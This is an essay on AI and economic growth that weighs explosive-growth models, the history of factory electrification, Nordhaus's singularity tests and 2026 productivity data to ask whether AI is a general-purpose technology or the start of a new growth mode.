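The threshold is now about 15 percent. Nearly all of the drop comes from assuming that chip research will keep producing gains as it did in the past. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to trigger explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

The 13 percent figure also assumes that work only people can do never holds back the rest. With the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, growth would gradually slow unless machines kept taking over new tasks quickly. Just above the threshold, the acceleration could take many decades to become dramatic. In one illustrative calculation without weak links, machines do all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. The model also implies that automating 8 percent of tasks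 would double the long-run growth rate. World growth shows no sign of such a doubling yet, perhaps because machines do less than 8 percent of tasks, because the effect takes time, or because weak links hold growth back.

Software research alone might be enough to start a new growth mode. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed, but finds it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth.

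Limited resources would eventually stop any such process. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is ten doublings, about as many as farming or industry has had. If energy use grew in step with output and both doubled every 18 months, the economy would reach that level in 15 years. Governments could slow growth sooner, though this might be hard. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machines, but smugglers took both abroad.

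Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it about as likely as not, if AI that can do most human work arrives this century. In an earlier survey, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per head would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. But the survey did not mention AI, and few of the experts specialised in forecasting that far ahead.

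### How exact the numbers have to be

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that a tiny change in one number can completely change these results, which seems to make them worthless as forecasts. In the simplest model of this kind, growth eventually fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1, but output becomes infinite in a finite time if the exponent is slightly above 1.

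The reply is that accelerating growth doesn't need an exact value. In the table, with $r$ at 0.32, any $d$ above 0.68 produces accelerating growth, while steady growth happens only at exactly 0.68. Davidson cites a proof that steady growth needs an exact value in a wide class of growth models, so the same objection applies to anyone who predicts steady growth of 2 or 3 percent for the rest of the century.

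That answers the complaint about exactness, but forecasts of how fast growth would become still depend heavily on differences in labour's exponent that are too small for anyone to measure. In a version of Hanson's model where technology improves with experience, lowering the exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, as machines begin to replace people, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, there is no steady growth rate.

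The measured numbers might also stop applying in an economy full of machine researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of a pizzeria that puts its profits into making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and not all the ideas for making pizza carry over. If new products keep spreading research more thinly, each firm can have increasing returns while the whole economy does not. One recent growth model produces steady growth in this way, without needing a parameter to have an exact value. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population.

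Another weakness in the premise about research is that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because people can divide a problem into only so many useful pieces at once. For example, a million extra researchers can't finish a five-year crop trial in a week. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that past data support this less well than people suppose.

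### Machines as makers of knowledge

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he told readers of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

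A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. In Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

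Machines can therefore produce important new knowledge, and sometimes they do the central part of the work. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without the physical trials that a new crop or drug needs. A few famous results also don't show how fast knowledge as a whole is growing.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only some of the branches, a thousand copies will clear those branches sooner but won't reach any others, which would be a level effect. A growth effect requires the robots' reach to keep extending. The recent proofs show that AI's reach now extends to problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

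AI companies are the natural place to look for faster research, since they use the best models and know the most about them. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

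In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI now helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people.

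Both accounts could be largely true. American companies greatly increased their research effort in the twentieth century without speeding up economic growth. AI may likewise be doing more of the work needed to keep progress steady. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement. The October report is better evidence about pace because it compared progress with a measured trend, although the company chose the measure. So far, research at one leading lab relies heavily on AI but hasn't clearly sped up.

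### Results that few people understand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of AI. Its committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the paper. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

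Having more papers to read can make it harder to learn from any of them. In the paper-plane experiment by Fay and colleagues, students who had to look at more planes learned less from them. Limiting submissions and asking authors to explain their work could make it easier to tell whom to learn from. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three works by a candidate from July 2026 or later, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

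People can sometimes use a result without understanding it. A farmer could plant improved wheat without knowing how the breeder had produced it, and a mathematician can rely on a theorem that a computer has checked without reading the proof. But Mokyr's history of technology suggests that people who don't know why something works soon run out of ways to improve it. If nobody understood a proof, mathematicians would know that the theorem was true but wouldn't learn a method they could use on the next problem.

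Explanations have followed quickly in the best-known cases. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof that appeared five days after the first and was less than a two-hundredth of its length. Three computer scientists who published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network said that the main ideas came entirely from AI and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified them.

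If people have to explain every result, the number of people who can do so will limit how fast usable knowledge accumulates, however many machines are making discoveries. Machines might take over the explaining too, or build directly on each other's results without waiting for anyone to understand them. That could work well for theorems, which a computer can check. But somebody still has to decide whether to trust a new drug or bridge design that no person can explain.

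## Is AI a general-purpose technology or a new growth mode?

If AI changes work in every industry but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, as electricity did, it will be a general-purpose technology rather than a new growth mode. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes both possibilities in a climate model. In one scenario AI affects growth about as modestly as earlier information technology did, and in the other it starts a new industrial revolution.

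In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, it keeps getting better and cheaper for its users, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau later used these criteria to compare electricity with computing.

A technology can meet the third criterion, by leading to many other inventions, without permanently raising the growth rate. Electric lifts, refrigerators and radios, for example, each raised output once. Growth stays higher only if new uses keep arriving faster than inventions did before, and people eventually run out of good uses for any one technology.

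### Electric motors in American factories

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but electricity took decades to change manufacturing. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the power for driving machinery around 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78 percent.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts. According to History News Network, owners built such factories on many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work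 and stop one without stopping the rest. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon a factory that still worked.

The gains were large when they came. David and Wright report in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* that American manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth of 5 percent a year raises productivity by 63 percent in ten years. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, the acceleration added about a percentage point a year to national productivity growth.

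Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, plotted American productivity growth by decade since 1890. Growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Electricity and other inventions of the period probably contributed to the rise, but the slowdown makes it look like a very long level effect rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate. Over the whole period, income per head stayed close to its old trend.

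Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the electricity and computing eras were similar. In earlier work they had predicted that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s, while the economist Robert Gordon expected less from computers. So far Gordon looks closer to the truth, since American productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

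### Inventing a way to invent

Some inventions change how people invent. In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn and called it the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders produced inbred lines of corn and crossed them to get plants with higher yields. A hybrid that did well in Iowa could do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop hybrids for each region. The method for making better varieties was worth more than any one variety.

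The economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern have argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, may be both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. Hybrid breeding is a method of inventing better crops, but researchers can use AI to predict, search and design in many fields. This would change how knowledge is accumulated and applied, which is the strongest reason to think that AI could be more than a general-purpose technology like electricity.

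A better research method still doesn't necessarily raise the long-run growth rate. In Jones's research equation, $\beta$ measures how strongly growth slows as knowledge accumulates. If the productivity of researchers, $\delta$, grows at the rate $g_\delta$ and their number at $g_H$, knowledge eventually grows at

$$g_A = \frac{g_H + g_\delta}{\beta}.$$

If a method raises $\delta$ only once, $g_\delta$ is zero afterwards and growth returns to its old rate. The table uses $\beta = 2$ and starts with knowledge growing by 1.5 percent a year and the number of researchers by 3 percent.

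| What AI does to research | Growth just after | Growth eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each researcher's productivity once | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Raises each researcher's productivity by 3% a year | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but the number of researchers stops growing | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Replaces researchers with machines whose number grows by 20% a year | 1.5% | 10% |

In the first row, AI has a level effect: knowledge ends up 41 percent greater than it would have been. Hybrid corn fits this case, but only within one field of knowledge. In the second row, AI has a growth effect, so knowledge grows faster, but only while the method keeps improving. In the third row, AI improves research every year without speeding up growth, because it only makes up for the missing researchers. This third case deserves more attention than it gets, because world population is likely to level off this century.

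In the fourth row, machines would be the growing research workforce. If they also improved their own design, growth could keep accelerating. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), this would require each one-unit gain in AI capability, on the paper's scale, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper recommends that companies publish the figures outsiders would most need to check this: how fast algorithms inside the labs are becoming more efficient, how the labs divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

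### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A model can improve in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff, settle who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulators. People and organisations change slowly, especially where errors are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. They also expect more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

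The history of electric motors supports their claim about timing. Rapid progress on hard problems, such as AI's recent proofs in mathematics, doesn't refute them, because they never claimed that the methods would improve slowly.

But slow adoption can delay a new mode without preventing it. Farming took thousands of years to spread and still raised the world's growth rate. In the long run, the case against AI being a new mode depends mainly on the claim that people will keep a large share of the work after AI has spread.

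Daron Acemoglu estimated the size of the gain in 2024 by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average saving on each. For example, if AI takes over tasks worth 5 percent of output and cuts their cost by 15 percent, productivity rises by about 0.75 percent. Spread over ten years, that gain is too small to notice, as is the 0.12 percentage points a year in the scenario based on Acemoglu's work.

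AI can do far more now than it could in 2024, so a calculation made today would probably use a larger share of tasks. If those tasks made up 30 percent of output and AI cut their costs by 50 percent, the same multiplication would give a gain of 15 percent, or about 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years. That would be a historic boom, but it would end once AI had taken over those tasks. Even with updated numbers, Acemoglu's method would not forecast a new growth mode, because it measures a one-time gain. It also gives little weight to AI speeding up research, which is how AI could raise the growth rate itself.

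Measured productivity has grown faster since Acemoglu's estimate than it did in the 2010s, but this doesn't settle whether he was wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated growth at 2.0 percent a year since late 2019, later revised to 2.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. That increase is several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate. But the period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the increase and may explain very little of it.

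One of Nordhaus's early readers saw AI as one more in a long line of technologies. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas sufficiently advanced AI would replace the intelligence that makes human work distinctive. Flying an aeroplane with one pilot instead of two doubles each pilot's output, but if aeroplanes need no pilot at all, the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights.

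The most important difference between AI and electricity is that AI could eventually do nearly every task. An electrified factory still needed people for most of its tasks, so its owners could not multiply output just by buying more motors. AI has the same limit until it can do nearly everything. For example, drones often have operators on the ground, and if every ten aircraft need one supervisor, the number of supervisors eventually limits the number of flights. Each person produces much more than before, but this raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

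People may also keep finding new work as AI masters today's jobs. Nordhaus discusses a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. He thought that superintelligent machines would automate new tasks faster than innovation created them, because the machines would also take over the work of automation. He called this highly speculative. AI already writes software that automates other work, so the idea that machines could take over automation is less speculative than it was in 2017, but nobody has shown that they can keep up with new tasks across the whole economy.

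### What the latest figures can show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government's first estimate had been 3.4 percent. Growth was 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, so one quarter is weak evidence of the trend. Even if the economy kept growing at 4.3 percent, it would double every 16 or 17 years, about as fast as in Hanson's industrial mode.

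Much of the recent growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software. A new data centre adds to output while it is being built, even if no one later finds a good use for it. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that imports of computer chips subtracted from growth and that data centres were squeezing out home building, which fell at a 3.3 percent rate.

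Productivity is better evidence because it compares output with the hours people worked. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The increase over the full year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which equals the average since 1947. The 3.6 percent figure came out before the government revised its estimate of output upwards, so productivity may have grown somewhat faster.

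Economists disagree about what such numbers mean. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the economics of technology, estimated productivity growth of roughly 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and interpreted this as an AI take-off. His evidence was that output kept growing although employers added only 181,000 jobs all year. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports *The Economist*'s estimate of 1.9 percent and notes that such gaps between output and employment are common. The official figure was 2.1 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

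A broader measure of productivity also accounts for machines and other capital. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* gives a preliminary official figure of 0.8 percent for this measure's growth in 2025, so a good part of the rise in output per hour probably came from more equipment.

Brynjolfsson argues that companies spend years investing and reorganising before they benefit from a technology like AI. Electric motors followed the same pattern, and their productivity boom eventually ended. He could therefore be right that AI will make productivity take off, even if AI is not a new growth mode.

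Small changes in growth take a long time to confirm. Suppose chance typically moves yearly productivity growth up or down by 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of an average over $n$ years is then $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 36 years of data to distinguish a rise of half a point from luck at the usual two standard errors. Economists may therefore argue for decades about whether AI has had a modest effect, but they would notice growth of 20 percent within a year or two.

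An AI company's sales can grow many times faster than the economy even if no new growth mode has begun. Some of the money a company like Anthropic earns may previously have gone to other software firms, just as Lotus took customers from VisiCalc. Customers also pay for experiments that fail. Rising sales do show that people expect AI to be useful, but they are weak evidence about the long run. So is a slowdown in sales growth, which is normal for a company that has become large.

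Falling costs are also not enough on their own to produce a new growth mode. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by about half every year or two from 1940 to 2014. American income per head kept growing at roughly the same rate over that period. Cheaper AI makes a new mode possible, but total spending on AI also has to rise as its price falls.

### Nordhaus's tests

In Nordhaus's model, what matters is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Let $s$ be the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Then

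$$g_Y = s\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-s)\,g_L,$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_A$ is how fast capital improves, $g_K$ is how fast its quantity grows and $g_L$ is the growth of the labour force. If capital improves by 10 percent a year, this adds 4 percentage points to growth when $s$ is 0.4 and 8 points when it is 0.8. The additional output also pays for more capital. When capital can readily replace labour, $s$ keeps rising and growth accelerates, even though technology never improves any faster than before.

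Nordhaus's threshold for a "singularity" is growth of 20 percent a year. In a simulation with a fixed labour force, growth passed that threshold when capital's share reached about 80 percent, and it became explosive after about 70 years. Nordhaus drew six tests from the model, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of them monthly. The last column gives the tracker's ratings as of July 2026.

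| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | ambiguous | dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | positive | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | negative | dropped, could go either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | positive | mild to strong evidence |
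| Official figures miss large productivity gains | negative | dropped, no regular data |

Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, counted four of the six predictions as rejected. Nordhaus's two positive results implied that a singularity was still far off. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. But the share doesn't rise at a steady pace in the model, so extrapolating in a straight line is a poor way to forecast the date.

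The Stanford researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of their twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of transformation and two give strong evidence. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both are continuing old trends, which makes them weaker evidence than their rating suggests. The method compares recent values with where the trend stood in 2010, so a share that was already rising before modern AI can count as strong evidence just because it kept rising.

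The test of whether capital can replace labour may also be less decisive than Nordhaus supposed. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models runaway growth without assuming that capital readily replaces labour in general. In the model, machines learn tasks from data that the economy produces as it operates. Accumulating either data or capital alone would produce only limited growth, but each makes the other more useful, and together they make output infinite in a finite time.

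### Observations that would separate the two readings

Several of Nordhaus's signs would appear whether AI is a general-purpose technology or a new growth mode. Electric motors also raised productivity growth for a time, and any computing boom increases information technology's share of capital. Effects that a general-purpose technology would not produce are more useful tests.

| What to watch | If AI is a general-purpose technology | If AI starts a new mode |
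|---|---|---|
| Growth once AI is in use nearly everywhere | falls back towards its old rate | stays far higher |
| Spending on AI as it gets cheaper | levels off as a share of income | keeps taking a larger share |
| Demand for people | moves to tasks that AI can't do | falls even in new kinds of work |
| Human labour needed to make more machines | remains a substantial cost | shrinks towards nothing |
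| Research with a fixed number of people | speeds up for a while | stays faster or keeps accelerating |

The most direct test is how fast the economy grows after AI has spread, but that could take decades to observe. The share of spending that goes to AI can be tracked sooner. The climate model mentioned earlier calculates how much of its output an economy should put into AI. This best share falls over time if AI only speeds up innovation, because ideas become harder to find, but generally rises if AI only automates tasks. Companies may not invest the best amount, and they can all be too optimistic at once, so it is important to interpret their spending carefully during an investment boom.

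One indicator in the Stanford tracker measures how much human labour goes into making machines. It splits each dollar spent on electronics into the share that goes to workers and the share that goes to the owners of capital, counting the whole supply chain, including mines, power stations and chip factories. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines without paid human work, which would remove the limit that stops most fast-growing sectors from taking over the economy. So far, capital's share has been flat or falling slightly.

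Interest rates could be an earlier sign of faster growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier version of its tracker and has since changed the rating to mild evidence. But rates can also rise because governments borrow more or because companies compete for money to build data centres. Such competition would also occur in an ordinary investment boom.

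Total growth could be one of the last indicators to change, because a small sector adds little to it even when growing very fast. If machines were beginning to reproduce themselves without much human help, the effect should appear in the costs of chip factories and power plants well before it appears in gross world product.
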